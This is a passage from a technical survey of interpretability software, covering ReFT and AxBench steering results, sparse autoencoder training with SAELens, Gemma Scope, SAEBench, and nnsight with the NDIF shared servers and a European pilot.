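LoReFT's most striking result may be in instruction following, where it reached a win rate of 81.9% after training on only 1,000 examples for 18 minutes on one GPU. This was slightly above LoRA trained on the full data. The trained edit took up about a megabyte, which is a good argument for interventions that people can save and share. The result is much weaker evidence about how the model works because, as the ReFT paper acknowledges, the edits may create new causal pathways instead of using ones the model already had.

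### How these methods did on AxBench

The next large comparison was *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025). It tested how well different methods could make Google's Gemma-2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the two-billion-parameter model and two in the nine-billion-parameter model, and applied the steering methods through pyvene.

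Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporated the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0, as when an answer talks about the bridge but ignores the question.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
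|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the team put that instruction before the question. ReFT-r1, a new variant, learns a single direction for both detecting a concept and steering towards it. Difference in means adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features out of many, and the team steered with one of these features.

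LoReFT did well among the trained methods, beating LoRA on both models. It matched prompting on the smaller model but fell well behind on the larger one. If someone just wants the model to mention a bridge, asking it to is easier and works better. In detecting a concept in text, difference in means, probes and ReFT-r1 all did slightly better than prompting. But even a method as simple as counting words was not far behind, so the test may have been too easy to distinguish the methods.

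In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly dispute the poor result for sparse autoencoders, arguing that the features had bad labels. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches, and got steering scores close to LoRA's but below prompting's. Wu's team had already blamed the automatic labels for part of the problem. But Jørgensen and Hansen also discarded features that seemed unlikely to steer well, while AxBench took its concepts from a general list, so their result applies to the best features rather than typical ones.

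### Adoption and maintenance

At least one established finetuning library quickly adopted ReFT. Adapters, an extension of Hugging Face Transformers, added LoReFT and two variants in version 1.0.0, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of adapters*. The announcement dates from August 2024, four months after the ReFT paper. Version 1.1.0 fixed errors in how ReFT handled text generation and in how it kept its directions perpendicular. AdapterHub's *Adapter Methods* explains the edits as small modules placed after each layer, a design finetuning software already used. The developers wrote their own implementation, so people can use ReFT without installing pyvene.

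It is less clear whether PEFT, Hugging Face's library for parameter-efficient finetuning, added ReFT. A contributor proposed adding it in about April 2024 and submitted code. ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/peft issues and pull requests* lists both as closed, which can mean either accepted or abandoned. Researchers have kept working on the method. *HEFT* (2025) mentions FedReFT, for training across many separate devices, and CS-ReFT, for combining several skills.

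Much of the best-known work with pyvene has come from its own developers. AxBench shares seven of its eight authors with the pyvene paper, and ReFT came from the same group. The group had developed DAS without the library and would very likely have developed ReFT without it too, perhaps some months later.

There are few signs of recent development. In November 2026, the newest version listed on pyvene's PyPI page, *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*, was 0.1.8. It was uploaded using a version of Python from April 2025, so the release is no older than that. The page still describes pyvene as under active development, but that description may be years old.

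Slow maintenance matters more for pyvene than for a script of hooks, because a saved intervention depends on the library. The configuration printed in Wu's tutorial records the intervention type as the name of a pyvene class. Anyone who downloads such a file in a few years will need a version of pyvene that still works with their version of Transformers.

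## Training and sharing sparse autoencoders with SAELens

SAELens trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and loads ones that other people have already trained. Sharing SAEs is useful because researchers can use the features of an SAE trained on one layer of a model to study many different behaviours, whereas an intervention trained in pyvene is usually specific to one task.

### What an SAE computes

The basic design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) set it out in *SAEBench*, has two parts. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of feature values $h$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

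$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D h + b_D$$

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the feature values, which keeps most of them at zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature and has a fixed length of one. Otherwise training could halve every feature value and double every column, which would lower the second term without changing the copy.

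As an example, suppose an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its input is an activation with only two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$. The encoder uses the same directions, so $W_E x = (3, 4, 5)$. With encoder biases of −4, −4 and −0.5, the feature values are $h = (0, 0, 4.5)$. The decoder, which has no bias here, returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.25, so with $\lambda = 1$ the loss is 4.75. The first two features could have reproduced the activation exactly with values of 3 and 4, but the loss would have been 7, because the penalty is lower for one feature that fits than for two that have to be combined.

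It also makes the copy too small. A value of 5 for the third feature would give a perfect copy, but the loss would be 5, so training moves the value to 4.5, where the loss is lower. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the example, with $k = 1$ and no encoder biases, this gives (0, 0, 5) and a perfect copy. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number for each token. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged.

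Real SAEs are much bigger. Gemma-2-2B's residual-stream vectors have 2,304 numbers, so an SAE with 65,536 features for one layer has about 302 million parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-2 small.

### What a training run needs

The formulas take perhaps ten lines of PyTorch. Most of the code in a training run handles other tasks, as in the recipe Karvonen and colleagues used for their benchmark.

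They trained each SAE on activations from 500 million tokens. Storing these for one layer of Gemma-2-2B at two bytes per number would take about 2.3 terabytes, so it is often easier to run the language model alongside the SAE and discard activations after use. Because tokens from the same text tend to have similar activations, the team drew random batches of 2,048 from a buffer of 250,000 activations and refilled it when it was half empty. It isn't clear how much this shuffling helps. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* describes three early runs without shuffling that, to the author's surprise, seemed better than carefully tuned runs with it.

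Activations also differ in size between layers and models, so a learning rate that suits one layer may fail on another. The team scaled the activations to a standard size by dividing them by a constant. After training, they folded the constant into the SAE's weights so that users could supply unscaled activations.

Some features stop firing during training and may never recover, because ReLU gives them no gradient while they are inactive. To prevent this, the team initialized the decoder as the transpose of the encoder and increased the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5,000 steps.

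Poor handling of these dead features can reverse a result. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first announced *SAEBench*, they reported that ReLU SAEs had relatively little feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, an SAE might have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". It can reduce its sparsity penalty by building the first into the second, but then the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short", with no obvious reason why. After the team improved how it trained its ReLU SAEs, those SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The team believes the earlier ones scored well because so many of their features were dead.

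A researcher also has to check the finished SAE. The usual measures are $L_0$, the average number of features active on a token, and loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's copy replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace it. If these are 3.0, 3.35 and 10, the SAE recovers 95%. Even a mediocre copy can score well, because zeroing a whole layer's activations increases the loss so much.

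Finally, researchers need to save the weights in a format that other people can load. The file has to specify the model and layer, the SAE's design and any normalisation, or a user may feed the SAE the wrong activations.

Hooks provide the activations for training a sparse autoencoder and let researchers insert its reconstructions back into the model to test the effect on loss. The rest of the work of training and sharing sparse autoencoders has little to do with access to a model's internals.

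### What SAELens adds

SAELens lets users set all of this up in one configuration. According to its guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the user chooses a model, a dataset on Hugging Face, a hook point and the type and size of SAE. The library can stream the text so that training starts before the whole dataset has downloaded. It manages the buffer, offers normalisation and gradual penalties as settings, and logs measures such as sparsity and dead features. Someone who wants to try many settings on one layer can save the activations to disk first. The guide estimates that one A100 GPU can train a decent SAE for a real language model in hours.

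The library also saves its users from following and implementing every change in training practice themselves. Version 6, which piwheels' *sae-lens* dates to 14 July 2025, removed "ghost grads", an earlier remedy for dead features. It also raised the default JumpReLU bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 so that sparsity responds more readily during training.

For sharing, SAELens uploads an SAE to Hugging Face with a file that records its training settings, which other people can copy as a starting point. Loading one takes a few lines:

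```python
collection = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical"
member = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(collection, member)

features = sae.encode(activations)
rebuilt = sae.decode(features)
```

The names in this example refer to entries in a registry of pretrained SAEs. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* had described the problem this registry addresses, which was that SAEs and their data were in different places "in wildly different formats". SAELens converts several of these formats to its own, including the format of a rival library, dictionary_learning. It also hides some technical differences between types of SAE. For instance, a BatchTopK SAE needs a whole batch to determine which features to keep, so SAELens saves it as a JumpReLU SAE, which can process a single prompt.

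In their guide to version 6, the SAELens developers say they expect most users to load SAEs and not train any.

SAELens was developed around TransformerLens and used its hook points to specify where in a model an SAE belongs. TransformerLens is still the recommended source of activations for training, but SAELens can also use Hugging Face models directly. A trained SAE is an ordinary PyTorch module, and the SAELens documentation explains how to use one with PyTorch hooks or nnsight. Version 6 separated SAE training from the code for language models, so people can also train SAEs on vision models.

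In May 2026, SAELens users still had to install TransformerLens, even if they never loaded a model with it. DepScope's *sae-lens*, an entry in an index of software packages, listed TransformerLens among the dependencies of version 6.43.0 that month.

### Other groups built their own

Anthropic published its first major SAE study in October 2023, and Neel Nanda posted an open-source replication the same month. Joseph Bloom then trained SAEs on every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 small. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* links to the weights and the code for training and loading the SAEs.

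Alternatives to SAELens soon followed. The dictionary_learning library, by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller (2024), gets its activations through nnsight. OpenAI released code with its June 2024 paper on TopK SAEs, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, based its Sparsify library on roughly the same recipe. In October 2024, the OpenMOSS group published *Llama Scope*, a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, with its own training library. According to OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, the group's newer software generates, buffers and shuffles activations without SAELens, though its hook names follow TransformerLens's style.

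Sparsify has few settings and never stores activations on disk, so it can handle very large models and datasets without extra storage, but it must run the language model again for each new choice of settings. SAELens supports more designs and lets the user choose whether to store activations, but it has more options to set. dictionary_learning has been popular with people who develop new kinds of SAE. Poché and colleagues also list Overcomplete and ViT-Prisma among the packages that can learn such features.

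At least five groups had published training code within about a year of Anthropic's study, so SAE training would have spread without SAELens, though a small group might have lost a few weeks adapting someone else's code. The registry would have been harder to replace, because another set of training code would have introduced yet another format.

### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind trained the best-known open SAEs, Gemma Scope, without relying on SAELens. The first release covered models in the Gemma 2 family. The *Gemma Scope* paper says the team used Mishax, an internal tool, to access the models' activations. It also links to the company's own tutorial on training JumpReLU SAEs in PyTorch and JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. The team almost certainly used in-house code for the training too.

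The second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), is much larger. It covers every layer and sublayer of Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs and transcoders, which are similar networks that learn to predict a component's output from its input. Google DeepMind again used Mishax to collect the activations.

Outside researchers, however, commonly load these SAEs through SAELens. The first loading example on the library's front page uses a Gemma Scope SAE, and Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the four-billion-parameter model lists SAELens as the library to use. The sample code on Google's page has placeholders instead of the SAE's name and follows SAELens conventions from before version 6. It was probably generated from a template, so it isn't strong evidence of what DeepMind's researchers recommend.

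Visitors to Neuronpedia can also look up features without loading anything. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, count more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2 on the site, across ten versions of Gemma 3. They also note that SAELens and Neuronpedia now belong to the same organisation. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced material for Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in November 2025, and more SAEs in May and June 2026.

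SAELens saves more work when researchers run the same experiment on SAEs from several sources, such as Google, OpenMOSS and a student's GitHub page, than when they use a single release. Researchers could have used Gemma Scope without SAELens, for example, because Google released the weights openly with a tutorial on loading them, and the encoder and decoder need only a few lines of code.

### SAEBench

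SAEBench, for example, needed many comparable SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether newer designs were better or only scored better on the measures used to train them. Published SAEs differed in layer, training data and length of training as well as in design, so they trained their own on two models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with the same data in the same order. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 of these SAEs, covering seven designs, three sizes, two models and six levels of sparsity.

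The team scored the autoencoders on eight measures. Some test whether an autoencoder accurately reconstructs the language model's activations, or whether another language model can describe what a feature responds to. Others test whether features separate related ideas. In one, the researchers transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the language model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there.

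A design called Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures. It is trained to rebuild the activation from small groups of features as well as from the full set, which encourages it to keep general features alongside specific ones. It rebuilt activations slightly less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy and sparsity would have ranked it too low. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. Matryoshka's advantage in removing unwanted associations, such as a link between gender and profession, did not appear in the smaller Pythia model. The team suspects that Pythia represents such concepts too weakly for the test to work.

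Three of SAELens's four named authors worked on SAEBench, but the team trained its SAEs with dictionary_learning. According to SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the tests accept any object with `encode()` and `decode()` functions and a few settings, so SAEs don't have to come from a shared library. The tests can also load any SAE from SAELens by name, which makes existing SAEs much easier to test. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, the full set of tests takes just under two hours for an SAE with about 16,000 features. At that rate, testing 252 SAEs would take about 20 days.

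Later researchers have been able to use pretrained SAEs instead of training their own. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reuses all 252 SAEs, and *CE-Bench* (2025) tests its own measure of interpretability on 36 SAEs from six of the seven designs. If each team had trained its own set, these studies would have required much more computation and their results would have been harder to compare.

### SAEs against simpler methods

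SAEs have a mixed record against simpler methods. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks. On the Paris test, a version of distributed alignment search (the method behind much of pyvene) scored 0.87. They treated that score as a ceiling for SAEs because the method learns from labelled examples which attributes to separate. SAEs did better at detecting a concept from a single number, where they clearly beat individual entries of the residual stream. Those entries are a weak baseline, because there is little reason to expect each one to have its own meaning.

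AxBench showed that SAEs were far worse than prompting at steering models, and better labels closed only part of the gap. A user who already knows which concept to look for and has examples of it will often do better with a probe. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

Ordinary neurons are now an alternative to SAEs even for that purpose. PulseAugur's *Language Model Neurons Found to Be Sparse, Aiding Interpretability* summarises a study in which researchers found MLP neurons about as sparse as SAE features. They traced subject-verb agreement to a circuit of around 100 neurons, with no extra training.

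Google DeepMind says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given basic research on tools like SAEs a lower priority, although it still released its largest set of them. Neuronpedia broadened its collection in November 2026 by adding 8.6 million ordinary neurons from nine models, which researchers can study without an SAE.

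## Experiments on models too large for one laboratory: nnsight and its shared servers

Most of the research described so far used models that fit on one or two GPUs. Hooks work on larger models too, but someone has to own or rent machines that can run them. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which is more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold.

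nnsight's developers wanted many researchers to share one running copy of such a model. Plain hooks suit this badly, because the hook functions live in the same Python program as the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues therefore designed nnsight to describe an experiment separately from the model, so that a researcher can write it on a laptop and a server can run it.

### Recording an experiment as a graph

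They call this description an intervention graph. A network's forward pass is already a graph of values and operations, in which each operation takes in some values and produces a new one. The user's code forms a second, smaller graph of the same kind, and two sorts of link join it to the model's. A getter carries a value from the model into one of the user's operations. A setter carries a result back into one of the model's operations. If $V$ and $A$ are the model's values and operations, and $V'$ and $A'$ are the user's, the sets of getters and setters satisfy

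$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

If a user doubles the output of layer 5, for example, a getter passes that output to the multiplication, and a setter passes the result to layer 6.

The combined graph must not contain a loop. A user can read layer 5's output and use it to change layer 10, but using layer 10's output to change layer 5 takes two forward passes, because layer 10's output depends on layer 5's.

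In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman's team presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, an experiment went through four steps:

1. The user opens a `trace` block and writes ordinary PyTorch code in it. The model hasn't run yet, so nnsight supplies placeholders for the inputs and outputs of its modules.
2. Each operation on a placeholder adds a node to the graph and returns a new placeholder. nnsight can also try the operations on fake arrays, which have a shape but no contents, to catch mistakes early.
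3. At the end of the block, nnsight attaches PyTorch hooks to the modules the user mentioned and runs the model. Each hook carries out the part of the graph that depends on its module.
4. nnsight removes the hooks and keeps the values on which the user called `.save()`. It discards the others as soon as no later operation needs them.

For a remote run, nnsight writes the graph as JSON, a plain-text format, and sends it to a server, which performs the last two steps. Researchers can also store the graph and keep it under version control.

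### The three-neuron example

The experiment that makes Llama-3.1-8B answer "lie" instead of "truth" needed a hook function in plain PyTorch. In the syntax of nnsight 0.8.4, which came out on 23 November 2026, it looks roughly like this:

```python
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    target = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
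    target.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    logits = model.output.logits.save()

answer = model.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax())
```

Setting `remote=True` runs the block on a server, and removing it runs the same code on the user's own machine. The first line creates an empty model with only the right structure and shapes, so it doesn't load 16 gigabytes of weights.

The user no longer has to define a hook function or remove the hook afterward, but still needs to know that the neuron values are the input to `down_proj`. The path to the layers is also specific to Llama, a problem nnterp was written to solve.

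nnsight can also reach some values that hooks can't. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, the package page for version 0.6.2, a feature called `.source` rewrites a module's `forward()` function so that every operation inside it has its own access point. In GPT-2's attention block, a user can read what the attention function returns before the next matrix multiplies it. This doesn't help if a fast version of that function never builds the table of attention weights.

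### Newer versions run the code directly

By version 0.6.2, nnsight also no longer worked the way the ICLR paper describes. It now captures the user's code and runs it in a separate thread from the model. When the code needs a layer's output, the thread waits until a PyTorch hook delivers it, then continues with the real array. The user's code and the model alternate in this way until the forward pass ends. NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.8.4 describes much the same process, and neither version's description includes a recorded graph.

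The change makes ordinary Python more useful inside the block. For instance, an `if` statement can now depend on the size of an activation. This couldn't work in the usual way with placeholders, because the activation had no value while nnsight was recording.

In return, users have to request values in the order the model computes them. Code that requests layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because layer 2 has already run. This rule replaces the old loop check, since code that would have created a loop now fails by requesting a value too late. There are also new pitfalls. For example, in version 0.6.2, code placed after an open-ended loop over generated tokens never runs, because the loop keeps waiting for another token.

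### One copy of a model for many users

The server side of the project is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). *National Deep Inference Fabric*, the introduction to its server code, describes it as a research computing project for scientists and students. Most of its computing power comes from DeltaAI, a machine at a supercomputing centre in Illinois.

NDIF keeps several models loaded and sends each request to the right one. If a model is too big for one GPU, each GPU holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole experiment. Before the user's code uses an activation, the server gathers the activation's slices into one array, then splits it again afterwards. Users can therefore write the same code for a model on one GPU and a model on sixteen. With plain hooks, they might have to work out which slice each hook received.

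In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, users took turns on each copy of the model, so nobody had to reload it between experiments. The team planned to later combine several users' prompts in a single forward pass.

The server returns only the values that the user saved. This matters because activations take up a lot of space. In Llama-3.1-70B, each token has a vector of 8,192 numbers after each of the 80 layers, or about 1.3 megabytes at two bytes per number. Saving all these vectors for 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens would produce 131 gigabytes, while saving one logit difference per prompt would produce a few kilobytes in total. NDIF therefore suits experiments with small results. Users can also train a probe or a LoRA adapter on the server and download only the trained weights.

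### Why a graph is easier to share safely

Anthropic's Garçon needed a separate copy of the model for each user, because a hook containing arbitrary code could in principle change the weights for everyone or read another user's data.

An intervention graph can contain only operations that nnsight supports, including 217 basic ones on PyTorch arrays, and the server carries them out itself. A setter affects only the run it belongs to. Users work with a copy of the parameters, so they can't overwrite the originals. NDIF also relies on Hugging Face to check that the model's provider has given a user permission.

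Fiotto-Kaufman's team made this argument about the graph, and it doesn't automatically apply to the newer design. If users send captured Python code, the server has to restrict that code another way, perhaps by limiting which functions it can call or by isolating the process that runs it. Such protections can work well but are harder to get right than a fixed list of operations.

### Speed on the researcher's own machine

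Fiotto-Kaufman's team ran its speed comparison of baukit, pyvene, TransformerLens and nnsight on a machine with four H100 GPUs, using sentences from the indirect-object task. The full results cover three models, with all times in seconds:

| Library | Loading: GPT-2 XL | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Patching: GPT-2 XL | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
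| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

TransformerLens was slow at patching only on GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the three models. Each of its many hook points probably adds a little Python time, which overlaps with the GPU's work on a larger model. The team attributes TransformerLens's slow loading to converting the weights into a standard format. This happens once per session, so it adds about 15 seconds to an afternoon's work on Llama. Differences this small support the team's advice to choose by usability and features.

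The measurements also predate nnsight's switch to running code in a thread, so they don't show how fast the current version is.

### When a remote server is faster

The team then compared nnsight on the local machine with nnsight on an NDIF server, using Meta's OPT models. Times are again in seconds:

| Parameters | Local loading | Local patching | NDIF setup | NDIF patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
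| 125 million | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 30 billion | 11.3 | 0.91 | 0.3 | 1.30 |
| 66 billion | 23.7 | 1.89 | 0.4 | 2.74 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that remote execution is faster for models of three billion parameters or more. However, their setup and patching times add up to a slightly lower total on NDIF even at 1.3 billion. Patching itself was slower on NDIF at every size, so the whole gain comes from not having to load the weights.

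The speed advantage shrinks with every further experiment on the loaded model. On Llama-3.1-70B, NDIF saved about 43 seconds of loading but took 0.38 seconds longer per patch. Someone with the hardware to run the model locally would therefore be ahead after about 114 patches, fewer than the 336 needed for a single causal-tracing map of GPT-2 XL. Users can reduce the delay by grouping many forward passes into one request (a "session" in nnsight), but a busy public server would add waiting time. Speed is a good reason to use NDIF for a quick look at a large model, but not for a long study by someone who already has the GPUs.

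Petals, an earlier system from 2023, splits a large model across volunteers' computers, each of which hosts a few layers. To patch a layer, the researcher has to download its activations, change them and upload them before the next layers can run. NDIF instead sends the experiment to the server that hosts the model, so these activations never leave it.

Fiotto-Kaufman's team set up private copies of NDIF and Petals on a machine with one GPU, connected at about 60 megabytes per second. The two systems were about equally fast for ordinary forward passes, but NDIF was much faster for activation patching. Transferring activations would probably have taken even longer on a real Petals network, where the layers are spread across many homes and offices. Petals also returns only the activations that pass between layers, so researchers who want to change a single head have to run that layer themselves.

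### Whether engineering kept researchers on small models

NDIF would be most valuable if researchers wanted to study large models but couldn't. To support this, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers. They started with the 411 works cited in Ferrando and colleagues' primer on transformers, then removed surveys, papers without experiments on models, studies of closed or custom models, and anything from before 2019. For each remaining paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%.

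Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

The paper suggests that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. On their project page, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say more firmly that technical complexity and computing needs create substantial barriers.

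The survey shows the gap but gives little evidence about its cause. A shortage of GPUs can't explain why someone would choose a model that scores under 40%, because much better models of the same size were available for part of the period. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scores about 60% and needs little more memory than GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021 that several of the studies described earlier used. Work on some papers had probably begun before Mistral came out, but a researcher who kept using GPT-J in 2024 most likely had another reason.

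Researchers have several good reasons to study small models. A small model is much easier to understand in full, since GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads while Llama 2 70B has 5,120. Researchers also like to work on models whose circuits others have already mapped, which makes results easier to compare. Small models also make it practical to repeat an experiment thousands of times, as automatic circuit discovery requires.

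The sample is also narrow. All the papers come from the reference list of one primer, which concentrates on the kind of detailed analysis that is convenient to do on small models. The primer first appeared in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1 405B, so the survey is hardly evidence that researchers were neglecting models of that size.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that laboratories with A100 or H100 GPUs can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but that studying larger ones also requires splitting the model across several machines. This is difficult engineering work unrelated to interpretability. The difficulty could well explain why few people study the largest models, but not why so many study the smallest.

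### A European pilot

A trial in Germany was a small test of what researchers do with free access to a larger model. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe a European counterpart to NDIF at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences. They installed NDIF's open-source server software on a machine with eight 48-gigabyte GPUs. From 12 May to 25 June 2025, they gave access to 16 researchers from seven countries, chosen from 29 applicants partly because their work needed a lot of computing.

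Three models filled the machine's eight GPUs. GPT-2 small used one, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model used two, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model used five. GPT-2 small needs less than a gigabyte of memory, but it took up a whole 48-gigabyte GPU because the software couldn't put two models on one GPU. DeepSeek had trained both Llama models to imitate its much larger R1, which eDIF did not host.

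The participants mostly used GPT-2 and the eight-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the largest one, which had 70 billion parameters. Many of their requests for additional models were for small ones, such as Qwen and Gemma 3, although some also wanted larger models. This suggests that access to hardware isn't enough by itself to move researchers to large models. The evidence is weak, because six weeks is a short time and people new to a system tend to start with a small model. Still, if hardware had been their main obstacle, the participants should have used the largest model more.

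Daily requests rose to more than 700 near the end. The most popular methods were activation patching and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word predictions. Some participants waited up to 30 minutes to download activations, and the server sometimes froze or crashed, particularly with models split across GPUs.

About half of those who gave feedback estimated that eDIF had saved them 10–30% of their time, another third estimated 30–50%, and one person reported more. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants responded. The published percentages are consistent with only six respondents, so these estimates are largely anecdotal.

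The team also tried to run NDIF's software on a computing cluster at a university in Erlangen, which had eight AMD GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Moving from Nvidia to AMD hardware needed only minor changes. The bigger obstacle was that users of such clusters get a machine for a limited time, whereas a shared model has to stay loaded. Docker, the packaging system that NDIF uses, was also ruled out for security reasons. Other universities that want to offer a similar service on existing clusters are likely to run into the same problems.

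After the pilot, the Ansbach server was to remain open to selected users, and the organisers were negotiating for newer GPUs at Heilbronn University.

### The largest models, and NDIF in 2026

NDIF now offers researchers free remote access to large models. Users need a key, and a status page shows which models are available. NDIF also publishes instructions that coding agents such as Claude Code can load to write nnsight experiments. nnsight is still under active development, with version 0.8.4 released in late November.

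NDIF's website counts 32 papers as research that used NDIF, but this doesn't show how many needed a shared server. NDIF asks people to report work that used either nnsight or the servers, so the count may include papers whose experiments ran entirely on local machines. Even remote use doesn't always involve a large model. The package page illustrates running a model "you can't host" with Llama-3.1-8B, whose 16 gigabytes of weights fit on a good gaming graphics card.

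There is less evidence about the very largest models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank the early testers of a pilot programme on Llama 3.1 405B but report no findings from it. Their paper also includes sample code for training a probe on that model remotely. The code sets the activation length to 4,096, but the model's vectors have 16,384 numbers, so the code is an illustration, not a record of an experiment. In Germany, Heithoff's team hosted Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, on the Erlangen machine for testing, but also reported no research results.

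A well-funded group could study models of this size without NDIF. It could rent two machines with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each, or store the weights of Llama 3.1 405B at four bits per parameter, which reduces them to about 200 gigabytes but slightly changes the activations. Hugging Face Transformers can spread a model's layers over several GPUs, and PyTorch hooks still work when it does. The group would also need some time to get the model running.

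A student with a laptop and no computing budget may have no practical alternative to the shared servers. The donated hardware makes the experiment possible, though the experiment also depends on software that lets strangers share that hardware. Without a server, nnsight doesn't give the student access to a model too large for their own machine.

NDIF can't provide access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, because it doesn't have their weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could run the same kind of server themselves, which would let outsiders experiment on a model without being given its weights.

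## Hugging Face Transformers and the redesign of TransformerLens

nnsight runs the model code in Hugging Face Transformers, and so do pyvene and most scripts that use plain hooks. If Transformers itself offered uniform hook points and patching, researchers would have much less need for separate libraries. Since 2025 its developers have added several features that resemble parts of an interpretability library, though mostly for other purposes. The bigger change happened on the other side. In April 2026 TransformerLens stopped relying on its own transformer and adopted Hugging Face's model code.

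### What Transformers lets a researcher see

Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable*, published on 6 October 2025, sets out the maintainers' design principles for Transformers, which by then had a million lines of Python and more than 400 model architectures. One principle is that all models should take the same arguments and return the same outputs, with "hidden states and attentions exposed", and that tests should enforce this. Users could already request both outputs in 2019, three years before TransformerLens, so Hugging Face was committing to keep an existing feature, not adopting one from the specialised libraries.

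The newer features have these dates and purposes:

| Feature | Date | Stated purpose | Can it change activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom attention functions | March 2025 | Faster, cheaper inference | Yes, within attention |
| Debugger that logs every submodule | By October 2025 | Checking newly added models | No |
| Output capture through hooks | February 2026 | Safety with several threads, speed | No |
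| Replacement of module classes | March 2026 | Quantisation, fused layers, new architectures | Yes, by rewriting the module |

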